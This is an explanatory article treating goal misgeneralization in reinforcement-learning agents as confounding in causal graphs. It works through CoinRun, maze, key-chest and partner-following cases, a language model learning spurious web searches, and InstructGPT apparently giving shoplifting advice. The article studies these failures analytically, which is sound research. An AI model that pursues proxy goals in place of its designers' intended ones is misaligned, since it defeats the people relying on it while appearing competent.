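# Goal misgeneralization as confounding in a training environment's causal graph, and the limits of that account

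## What are goal misgeneralization and a causal graph?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the program still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

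One explanation of this behaviour uses ideas from the statistics of cause and effect. The software that built the training levels always put the coin at the end of the level, and the program learned to rely on the wrong one of the two. Judging this explanation requires a few terms from reinforcement learning and causal modelling.

### Agents, levels and goals

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions step by step. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, the reward, as it acts, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. CoinRun, for example, gives a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. The reward shapes the policy only through the situations the agent encounters in training, because nobody writes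 the goal into the policy directly.

In a game, those situations are levels. A procedurally generated level is one that a program builds from random numbers, so an agent can train on a great many layouts without anyone designing each one. This variety matters for skill because agents trained on too few layouts tend to memorize a sequence of moves. But the levels differ only in the features that the program varies. The training distribution is the range of levels an agent trains on and how often each kind occurs. The deployment distribution is the range it meets afterwards.

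*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) treats a goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step the agent takes. The intended goal is the one the designers want the agent to pursue. A proxy goal is a different goal that calls for much the same behaviour in most training levels but very different behaviour in some new ones. In the paper's example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". A maze with the cheese somewhere else is a distinguishing level, where a policy can be optimal for the proxy goal and still do badly on the intended one. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there gives no signal against the proxy. The risk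 of goal misgeneralization is greatest when distinguishing levels are rare in training and common in deployment.

### Wrong goal, lost skill or wrong reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the failure as one where a model that received correct feedback throughout training behaves, in a new setting, as though it were optimizing an unintended goal. They attribute a goal to a model when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, and they do not require the network to contain any representation of that task. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes competent performance towards unintended goals on inputs from outside the training distribution.

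The definitions differ on whether the model must still be able to carry out the intended task in the new setting. Shah and colleagues require this ability, at least after a little further tuning, and count its loss as a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and collect little reward.

An experiment with coloured spheres shows the difference between losing a skill and pursuing a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues used an agent that had learned to visit the spheres in the right order, largely by following a partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a failure of skill. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered competently around the obstacles and followed it, collecting repeated penalties even though it could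 observe its past rewards. It scored well below the 0 or 1 that doing nothing or acting at random would usually have earned, because it still had the skills to follow the partner.

Langosco and colleagues quantified the distinction in a small grid world where any accessible square could be the goal. For each recorded path, they compared the probability that an agent heading for some square would produce it with the probability that a fixed policy with no goal would. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's former location came from an agent. For a policy that had memorized one route and behaved randomly when it started elsewhere, that probability was 0.07. The method does not extend easily to large environments, where the sums become intractable and a sensible prior over goals is hard to specify.

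A badly specified reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralization, though the result can look the same from outside. Suppose the designers of a coin game had rewarded the agent for distance covered to the right, hoping that it would collect coins along the way. An agent that ran past a coin would then score well, and the fault would lie in the reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that in goal misgeneralization, the agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two problems by whether the feedback is incorrect or is correct but leaves several goals open, as in goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to predict whether computer code is correct, using labels that are always right. The agent may learn to predict correctness or to predict what the human engineer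 would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different predictions on code written to fool the engineer.

In practice, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from the effects of faulty feedback. InstructGPT, an early language model tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible case of goal misgeneralization, because the people who rated the model's answers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness and may have preferred such answers. If they did, the feedback was faulty.

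### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as the air pressure on a given day. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first from outside can affect the second even when every other variable in the graph is held fixed at some value. Each variable has a mechanism, a rule that sets its value from its direct causes, usually with some randomness.

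The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives an example that needs no technical background. A fall in air pressure lowers the reading of a barometer, and it also brings on a storm. The graph is:

barometer reading ← air pressure → storm

Air pressure affects both the barometer reading and the storm, so low readings and storms tend to occur together, though neither causes the other. A common cause like air pressure is called a confounder. The barometer reading is only a correlate of the storm.

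If a ferry stays in harbour during storms, the graph extends to air pressure → storm → ferry cancelled. The storm is a mediator, which means it lies on the path from cause to effect and transmits the influence. Air pressure correlates with cancelled ferries because it affects whether they sail, whereas barometer readings correlate with cancelled ferries because air pressure is a common cause of both.

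In an invented example, air pressure is low on 200 days out of 1,000. The barometer reads low on 90% of the low-pressure days and 10% of the others. Storms come on 70% of the low-pressure days and 5% of the others, whatever the barometer reads.

| Air pressure | Days | Days with a low reading | Storms on low-reading days | Storms on all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 180 | 126 | 140 |
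| Normal | 800 | 80 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 130 | 180 |

Someone who sees a low reading on the barometer should expect a storm with probability 130/260, or 0.50. This is the ordinary conditional probability P(storm | reading = low).

Now suppose someone fixes the pointer at "low" by hand every day. This is an intervention, written do(reading = low). It replaces the mechanism that used to set the reading, which cuts the arrow from air pressure to the reading, and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. A low reading is then no longer evidence about the air pressure. Storms still come on 180 days in 1,000, so P(storm | do(reading = low)) is 0.18, and fixing the pointer at "normal" would also give 0.18.

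The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines confounding as this difference between the conditional probability and the probability under intervention. In its toy population, lack of exercise leads to both excess weight and heart disease. The probability of heart disease is 1/3 among people observed to be overweight and 1/6 if an intervention makes everyone overweight.

The calculation assumes that an intervention on one variable leaves all the other mechanisms unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that this does not always hold in real systems. For example, giving a patient a treatment may change the patient's behaviour or how the outcome is measured.

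One can sometimes calculate the effect of an intervention without performing it. In the barometer example, one finds the storm rate at a low reading separately for low-pressure and normal days, then weights each rate by how common those days are: 0.70 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.18. This works because low readings occur at both kinds of pressure. With a perfect barometer, no day would combine a low reading with normal pressure, so the records would provide no storm rate for the second term. The requirement that every relevant combination of values occur in the data is called overlap, or positivity. The CoinRun training levels do not meet it because the coin is always at the end.

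### The confounding account

What may be called the confounding account applies this idea to agents. It treats goal misgeneralization as an agent's reliance on a variable that was confounded with the intended target in its training environment. In the coin game, the procedure that lays out the levels would be the confounder, like the air pressure. Running to the end would then be a kind of causal confusion, in which a learner relies on a correlate of the true cause as if it were the cause.

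Langosco and colleagues come close to this view. They trace the problem to features of the environment that predict reward in training but not elsewhere, and they suggest that certain training methods might help a model learn "the true cause of the reward it receives". Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the same situation without causal language, as incomplete coverage of the possible levels. Their description is accurate, but it doesn't explain why those particular levels are missing. The first advantage of the confounding account is that it traces the gap to a cause people can inspect, which is how the levels are made.

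It also supplies a test. An experimenter can intervene on the layout by placing the coin according to their own rule, then watch where the agent goes. A randomized drug trial works the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it. The same intervention is a remedy when made during training, because if the generator scatters the coins, the end of the level is no longer a reliable guide to the reward. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both found that more varied coin positions in training made the failure rarer or removed it.

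That much could be true of one well-chosen game and still fail as a general account. It treats the intended goal as a variable in the graph, like the position of the coin. Anyone can move a coin, but it is less clear what it would mean to change "what the designers want" and leave everything else in place, so it is unclear whether the intended goal is a variable at all. Wang and colleagues mention a comparable problem in medicine, where obesity is an ill-defined treatment because the same body-mass index can come about in different ways, and these need not have the same effect on the heart.

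The account also assumes that there is a fact about which feature the agent relied on, where a feature is a property of the input that a network's output may depend on. An agent that runs right in every training level may just be moving right, or it may be heading for the wall at the end or doing something that has no convenient name. Its behaviour in the training levels fits all of these descriptions. We need to establish whether its behaviour elsewhere or the network's internals can distinguish between them before "reliance on the wrong variable" has a definite meaning.

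People call a correlation "spurious" when a learner should not rely on it. The barometer's correlation with storms is a good reason to take an umbrella, and it misleads only someone who tries to prevent storms by moving the pointer or who relies on a barometer that is broken. Likewise, if every coin the agent ever meets is at the end of its level, running to the end will always take it to the coin. We may therefore be unable to tell from a graph of the training environment which correlations are spurious unless we know where the agent will be used.

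## How is the coin-at-the-end case drawn as a causal graph?

CoinRun is a good test case for a causal graph because a program builds every level, so anyone with the code can look up how the coin and the wall get their positions. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. The agent chose its moves from the screen's pixels and had no memory of earlier frames. Its character started on the left of each level, and the coin was next to a wall at the right end. Touching the coin earned the reward of 10 and ended the episode (one attempt at a level).

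In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the character could reach, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way.

Two other groups repeated the experiment and saw the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues posted randomly selected recordings on a page called *coinrun videos*, in which their agent goes to the end of the level instead of picking up the coin, and the episode runs out of time with no reward. *CoinRun*, by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), describes an agent that kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

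### The variables and their mechanisms

The graph can be drawn with six variables: the level generator's layout (G), the position of the end wall (E), the position of the coin (C), the agent's actions (A), the character's trajectory through the level (T) and the reward (R). *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which first described the game, explains that the program builds each level deterministically from a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices. G stands for that seed and the arrangement of platforms and obstacles it produces.

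The layout, the wall and the coin's starting place are fixed before the character moves. They are part of what *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) calls the context, the part of the situation that cannot change during an episode. The actions and the trajectory unfold step by step, and each affects the other. A causal graph cannot contain loops, so these two variables need a time index. The character's position at step t affects the action at step t, which affects the position at step t + 1.

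Each mechanism can be written as an equation. In the standard form, which Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set out, a variable equals some function of its direct causes and a random term U, which covers whatever the graph leaves out. For CoinRun the equations are:

| Variable | Mechanism in training | Mechanism in the random-coin test |
|---|---|---|
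| Layout | G = U_G (a random seed) | the same |
| End wall | E = e(G) | the same |
| Coin | C = E | C = c(G, U_C), a random reachable place |
| Action at step t | A_t = π(G, E, C, T_t, U_t) | the same |
| Trajectory | T_{t+1} = m(T_t, A_t, G, E, C) | the same |
| Reward | R = 10 if T reaches C, otherwise 0 | the same |

The training rule C = E leaves out the small gap between the coin and the wall. The function π is the trained policy, which no longer changes once training is over. The function m is the game's physics: platforms and walls block the character, and touching the coin ends the episode. The main arrows are:

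layout → end wall → coin → reward

actions → trajectory → reward

The layout, the wall and the coin also have arrows into the actions, because the agent can see them when they are on the screen. These arrows are provisional. If the trained policy never responds to the coin, for example, changing the coin's position cannot affect which action the policy picks from a given spot, so the arrow from the coin to the actions does not belong in the graph.

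### What the random-coin test changes

In an invented level, the wall is at position 60. In training, the coin is also at 60, so a character that runs to the end collects it, and R = 10. In the test, the wall is still at 60, but the coin is at 25, on a ledge above the path. The same policy takes the character under the ledge to the wall, and R = 0. The reward rule is the same in both cases, and R differs only because C has a different value.

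In the table, only the coin's rule changes. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define an intervention as replacing a variable's function with a new one, which may take different inputs. The random-coin test fits that definition because the coin's new rule uses a random draw instead of copying the wall's position. Schölkopf and colleagues call this kind of change a soft intervention because it changes how a variable gets its value. A hard intervention would fix the coin at one spot in every level. The coin must still be in front of the wall, so the two positions are not completely independent in the test, but in many levels they are now far apart.

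A medical intervention may disturb mechanisms other than its target, but a game's programmers can rewrite the line that places the coin and leave the rest of the code alone. The drop in reward must therefore come from the new coin rule combined with the unchanged policy.

In a follow-up check, jbkjr and Langosco (2021, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*) took a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published, and ran it on levels with randomly placed coins. Like the agent in the main experiment, this one ignored the coin unless it ran into it by accident. Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment under the post that the agent had been trained on an older version of the game, which draws grey squares in the top left of the screen, while the test levels came from a newer version without them. The check therefore changed both the screen's appearance and the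 coin's position. The agreement with the main experiment is reassuring, but a different result would have been hard to interpret.

### Two graphs for the same training levels

The equation C = E makes the wall a cause of the coin's position, as if the program built the wall and then put a coin beside it. But the program might instead work out both positions separately from the seed, with C = e(G). The graph would then be a fork:

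end wall ← layout → coin

In both cases the coin is next to the wall in every training level, so no number of training levels would be enough to distinguish the two graphs. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the general problem with storks and human births, which are correlated across Europe. Without further assumptions, it is impossible to tell from the correlation whether storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or something else, such as economic development, affects both.

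The random-coin test can't distinguish the two graphs because it overrides the coin's rule in both, but moving the wall would. If someone set the wall's position to 80 instead of 60 and let the rest of the program run, the coin would move to 80 in the first graph and stay at 60 in the fork. It would be faster to read the code that generates the levels.

The level generator is a confounder only in the fork, where it affects the wall's position and the coin's by separate routes. In the first graph, it affects the coin only through the wall. The agent would see identical levels either way, so it would have no basis for learning anything different. Whether CoinRun is a case of confounding therefore depends on a programming detail that cannot affect what the agent learns. The fact that the coin and the wall are always together does affect what it learns.

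### How much the coin affected the agent

A policy that cannot see the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often this would happen. Their agent ran past the coin to the end of the level less often than such a policy would, even when every coin in training had been at the end. (Adding some levels with randomly placed coins to training lowered the rate much further.) The comparison suggests that the agent did not wholly ignore the coin, and that the arrow from coin to actions belongs in the graph.

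Shah and colleagues ran a more direct test on their own agent. They made the coin invisible and changed nothing else, so the agent's skills could not differ between the two conditions. Its average reward was nearly the same with the coin visible or invisible. They concluded that the agent got its rewards by bumping into coins on its way to the end, without steering towards them. The two groups trained their agents separately, so both results could be right, but together they suggest that any influence of the coin was small.

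Armstrong and colleagues compared their agent with a simple policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving diagonally down and right. Over 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, the trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time and the simple policy 55.50%. They thought it plausible that the difference came entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. An agent that survives longer passes more coins, so the comparison is a poor measure of whether the agent noticed the coin. Their baseline also differs from the one in the original experiment, so the rates from the two experiments are not comparable.

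An agent can react to something without acting in order to get it. To test whether an agent is acting to get an outcome, Ward and colleagues propose guaranteeing that outcome in some other way and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. Someone who waters plants to make them grow, for example, would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway. Ward and colleagues report that the CoinRun agent kept going to the end of the level even with the coin placed directly in front of it, and infer that getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Applying their full definition would require checking every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which they say is infeasible in practice.

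### The critic, the actor and a wall with nothing solid in it

If the coin had little influence, the end wall is the obvious candidate for what the agent relied on. Langosco and colleagues tested this separately on the agent's actor, the policy that chooses actions, and its critic, which estimates the reward still to come. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to judge whether the actor's choices went better or worse than expected. As jbkjr and Langosco note, the agent does not directly use the critic's estimate to choose its actions. In a graph of the trained agent, the critic's estimate therefore has arrows from the screen but none to the actions.

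The researchers collected the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimate also suggested that the wall at the end mattered more than the coin, though they didn't rule out some effect of the coin. In training, the coin was always near that wall, so the critic's estimates were reasonable. In the test levels they were wrong, as one would expect from the confounding account, because they depended on the wall while the reward depended on the coin.

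Next, the researchers let the character run through the end wall. This intervention replaces the game's physics (the function m), a different mechanism from the one replaced in the random-coin test. An actor trying to reach the wall should stop there or come back after overshooting, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training, and the actor went straight past that spot.

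"Move right" fits the actor's behaviour better than "get to the wall", because a policy that never turns back after passing a place is hard to describe as heading for that place. This is a claim about what the trained policy does. The experiment cannot show that training favoured running on over stopping, because each training episode ended as soon as the character touched the coin at the wall, so no reward depended on whether the character would have stopped there.

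"Move right" has no variable of its own in the graph. The wall and the coin each have a position that an experimenter can change, but moving right is a pattern in the actions produced by the function π. jbkjr and Langosco call it an action-space proxy and say that, unlike the yellow coin, it could not have been identified as a simple feature of the agent's input. There is therefore no wrong object on the screen that would explain the actor's behavior.

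The agent also had two proxies at once, one in the actor and one in the critic. The difference is more surprising because the actor and critic shared most of their network and had separate layers only on top. Garcin and colleagues offer a possible reason. They compared agents whose actor and critic shared a network with agents whose actor and critic had separate ones, using the same training algorithm and the same family of games. With separate networks, the critic's internal representation carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's carried 20% less. The actor's representation also carried 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's carried 48% less. Choosing actions and predicting reward seem to favour different information. This is only indirect evidence about the CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic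 did not have fully separate networks.

So the question of which variable the agent relied on has no single answer. For the critic, it was roughly the distance to the end wall, which matched the distance to the coin only in training. The confounding account fits the actor less well. The character always started on the left and the coin was always on the right, so the character reached the coin by moving right. In the graph, the actions affect the trajectory and the trajectory affects the reward, so moving right was a real cause of the reward in every training level the agent completed.

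## Do the other documented cases have the same causal structure?

In CoinRun, the rule for laying out levels always puts the coin next to the end wall. Some other documented cases of goal misgeneralization involve a similar rule, but in others the intended and proxy goals are correlated for a different reason.

Langosco and colleagues group their cases by what the agent pursued: a direction, a location, one of several visible features of the goal, or an object useful for reaching the goal. Grouping them by causal structure, that is, by why the proxy earned reward in training, gives different groups. "Move right" in CoinRun is a directional proxy and the corner of a maze is a location proxy, but both earned reward in training because of how a program laid out the levels.

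### Cheese in the corner of a maze

Langosco and colleagues adapted a game in which a mouse looks for cheese placed at random in a maze. They trained an agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese in random places again. The agent went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

Their mazes came in different sizes, so the corner was in a different grid square from one maze to the next, and the cheese moved with it. The graph resembles the one for CoinRun:

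maze size → corner → cheese → reward

As with the coin and the wall, the graph would be a fork if the program worked out the two positions separately. The test replaces only the rule for placing the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with mazes that all measured 13 squares by 13 and had the cheese in the top left corner, so the positions of the corner and the cheese never varied. A quantity that never varies cannot correlate with anything, so strictly speaking there was no correlation for a common cause to explain. The walls and the mouse's starting square did vary, but the shortest path to the corner was always also the shortest path to the cheese. Agents trained only on these mazes still went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

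Moving the cheese does not always separate the two goals. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy gets no reward, and the mouse's behaviour in that maze is weak evidence about its goal.

Another maze in the same paper has a clearer common cause. The program picks a random open square and puts both the cheese and a dish there:

dish ← random square → cheese

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the dish easier to learn from by including it six times in the agent's input and the cheese once. They placed the two independently in the test. Agents that had trained on very few or no mazes with the two apart went for the dish.

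### The colour and shape of one object

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so location gave no clue to the goal. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there.

The graph can be drawn as a fork:

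position of the yellow patch ← position of the object → position of the line shape

But the yellow patch and the line shape are the same object described in two ways. No layout rule put them together, so the researchers could not separate them by moving anything and had to draw new objects instead.

The reward rule is also incomplete in the yellow-line maze. The agent earned its reward by touching the goal object, but nothing in training settled whether a red line or a yellow gem should count as that object. The cheese maze has no such gap, because cheese earns the reward wherever it is placed. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the yellow-line result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

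"Colour" is also more than one attribute. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a smaller version of the maze. They first noticed that the original test was flawed because the game shrinks each picture from 512 pixels a side to 64 before the agent sees it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the 89% may therefore reflect which object the agent could see.

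With the flaw fixed, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. A screen makes yellow by combining red and green, and the agent receives the red, green and blue channels as separate grids of numbers. On a black background, a red line does not appear in the green channel. An agent relying on that channel would go to the yellow gem because it was the only visible object, even if the agent had no preference for colour over shape.

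Ramanauskas and Şimşek found some support for this explanation. Among 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, those that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. One preference accounted for just over half of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56), so other influences, perhaps including shape, may also matter. The graph therefore needs a separate variable for each colour channel as well as one for the outline. Changing only the random seed used in training could change which of these an agent relied on.

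### Keys, chests and shields

In the keys-and-chests game of Langosco and colleagues, the agent collects keys in a maze, uses one key to open each chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

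Here the proxy is a cause of the reward:

agent's movements → keys collected → chests opened → reward

Keys are a mediator, because giving the agent an extra key in training would have let it open an extra chest, whereas moving the barometer's pointer doesn't change the weather.

Each key opens one chest, so a key is worth something only if there is a chest left for it to open. In the version built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was worth one chest. Their test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so the first three keys were worth one chest each and the other seven were worth nothing. The rules stayed the same, and only the numbers of keys and chests changed.

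It can also be hard to tell from a single move which goal the agent is pursuing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that an agent whose only goal is to open chests may still benefit from picking up several nearby keys at once, if the detour is short and lets it open later chests sooner.

Shah and colleagues describe a case with a similar graph, which they call Monster Gridworld. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The agent never earns anything for picking up a shield, but shields prevent losses:

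shields → fewer unprotected collisions → reward

One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In a test lasting 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. By destroying the monsters, the agent had made shields useless without anyone changing a rule or moving an object, and the longer episode gave it time to do this.

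The agent collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes, but it did not ignore apples. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a range from "prefer shields while there are monsters" to "always prefer shields".

### A partner who knows the order

The agent that follows a partner around coloured spheres comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). Each episode starts with a random order for the spheres, which is hidden from the agent. Visiting the next correct sphere earns 1 point and visiting a wrong one loses 1. The reverse order earns the same reward, so with n spheres the chance of guessing a rewarded order is 2/(n − 1)!, or 1 in 12 for five spheres. The partner is a scripted bot that knows the order.

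partner's path ← correct order → reward for each visit

This graph has the same structure as the barometer's, with the correct order in place of air pressure. With the agent's own visits held fixed, changing the partner's path would not change the reward. But the path was excellent evidence about the order, so following it was sensible in training.

The original experiments showed that the partner bot's path influences the agent. The bot demonstrated either a correct order or its reverse, which were equally rewarding. In 1,000 trials, every complete cycle the agent made went in the direction the bot had shown. When the bot demonstrated a wrong order for half an episode and then left, the agent kept following it from memory.

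Shah and colleagues used an "anti-expert" partner that always heads for an incorrect sphere. Which spheres are incorrect depends on the correct order, so the arrow from the order to the partner's path remains and only the rule relating them changes. They also tried a partner that moved at random, which removes the arrow. In training, the partner always headed for the correct spheres, so the agent had little chance to learn what to do when the partner and the rewards disagreed.

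It is debatable whether following the partner was an unintended goal. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the work, presents imitation as the ability the training was meant to produce. The training included an extra objective that drew the agent's attention to the partner's position. Shah and colleagues instead define the intended goal by the reward, which makes visiting the right spheres the goal and following the partner a proxy.

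### A tag on search questions

A recent experiment with a language model has the same fork. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward for a correct final answer. In each training run, the researchers added one cue, such as a tag resembling a reference to a web index, to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems.

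cue ← type of question → usefulness of a web search

They then intervened on the cue alone by giving the model the same mathematics problems with and without it. The table shows how often the model searched the web on problems from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and GSM8K, which they had not used in training.

| Cue added in training | DeepMath, without cue | DeepMath, with cue | GSM8K, without cue | GSM8K, with cue |
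|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| "Reference" tag | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

For models trained without any cue, adding one at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points.

The same fork did not always produce the same result. When Yang and colleagues instead attached programming cues to the mathematics problems, the model did not learn to run needless Python code on factual questions. Attaching programming cues to the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The graph shows that a shortcut was available in each arrangement, but not whether the model would learn it.

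The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. With the answer-tag instruction, the effect on DeepMath was 11.7 points when 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual questions, and zero when 70% were. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

This case fits the common-cause graph very well, but it is a less clear example of goal misgeneralization. The reward depended only on the final answer, so needless searches weren't penalized. Accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the web-index tag and 84.4% without it, so the model was still doing well on the reward it had trained on. (The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.) When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for each search that another language model judged unnecessary, needless searches fell to 0.3% or less. The original reward had left out something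 the designers wanted, so the reward was partly at fault.

### A number that never changed

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on simple arithmetic. They did not train it for the task but put ten worked examples in its prompt. In each example, a computer asks for the values of the unknowns in an expression such as x + y − 3 and then gives the answer. Every example had exactly two unknowns.

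Gopher asked for the right values when an expression had one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, but the model behaved as though it had to ask at least one question first.

number of unknowns → questions needed → questions the computer asks

Every example had two unknowns, just as every 13-by-13 training maze had the cheese in the same position. "Ask about the unknowns" and "ask at least once, then answer" call for the same behaviour whenever something is unknown. There is no second variable that could share a cause with the first. The tests with one and three unknowns exclude the simpler rule "always ask two questions".

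### The cases compared

A broader description covers nearly all of these cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses a causal model of the environment to define ambiguity between goals. If the training situations are ambiguous between the goal the designers reward and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. Such ambiguity does not require a common cause. Monster Gridworld fits this description only approximately, because its short episodes contained evidence that apples earned points and shields did not.

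The confounding account is the narrower claim that a common cause produced the ambiguity. This is true of the dish, the partner and the tag. It may be true of the cheese in the corner, depending on how the program is written and whether the mazes vary in size. It is false of the keys and shields, which helped to earn the reward, and of the arithmetic prompt, where one quantity stayed fixed.

| Case | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Relation between them | Intervention that separates them | Common cause? |
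|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Shared layout rule | Place the cheese elsewhere | Depends on the program |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Shared layout rule | Place the two independently | Yes |
| Yellow line | Reach the line | Reach the yellow object | Attributes of one object | Draw a red line and a yellow gem | Only if an object causes its own attributes |
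| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Mediator | Supply more keys than chests | No |
| Monster Gridworld | Collect apples and avoid attacks | Collect apples and shields | Mediator | Let the episode run on after the monsters are gone | No |
| Partner and spheres | Visit spheres in the right order | Follow the partner | Informative signal | Change how the partner chooses its path | Yes |
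| Tag on search questions | Search when it helps | Search when the cue is present | Informative signal | Add the cue to mathematics problems | Yes |
| Arithmetic prompt | Ask only about unknowns | Ask at least once | Condition that never varied | Set the number of unknowns to zero | No |

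## Is this confounding in the statistician's sense?

A common cause can link two variables without confounding the question someone wants to answer. Statisticians use "confounding" to mean bias in the estimate of an effect, while machine-learning researchers often use it for any misleading correlation. The looser use is common in work on imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert's recorded actions.

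### The brake light

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. One version gets images of the road and the dashboard, and another gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the version without the dashboard drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking lasts for several moments, so when the light is on, the driver will probably still be braking in the next moment. The network with the dashboard learns to brake only when the light is already on.

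In their graph, the previous view and action affect everything in the current view:

brake light now ← previous view and action → pedestrian in view now → driver brakes now

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in five simple control tasks and video games. This made the policies trained to copy an expert perform worse. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better on new recordings but earned less reward when it played. They also cite another group's driving experiment, in which adding information about the car's recent path improved the predictions but nearly halved the distance driven and raised collisions from 3.38 to 6.49.

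As a remedy, they first train a single network with random subsets of its inputs masked, which gives them a policy for every possible set of causes (2ⁿ sets for n input variables). They then intervene, either by running these policies and comparing the rewards or by asking the expert what to do where the policies disagree most. In the two control tasks, running the policies for tens of episodes was enough to identify the correct causes. Running them also raised rewards in the three video games, where asking the expert did not help.

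Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) extend the idea to goals in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. They say causal confusion can lead an agent to optimize for the wrong goal, and give CoinRun as an example. Some researchers go further and call goal misgeneralization a direct consequence of causal confusion, which they say is most likely when the "confounding variable" is easier to learn than the true cause.

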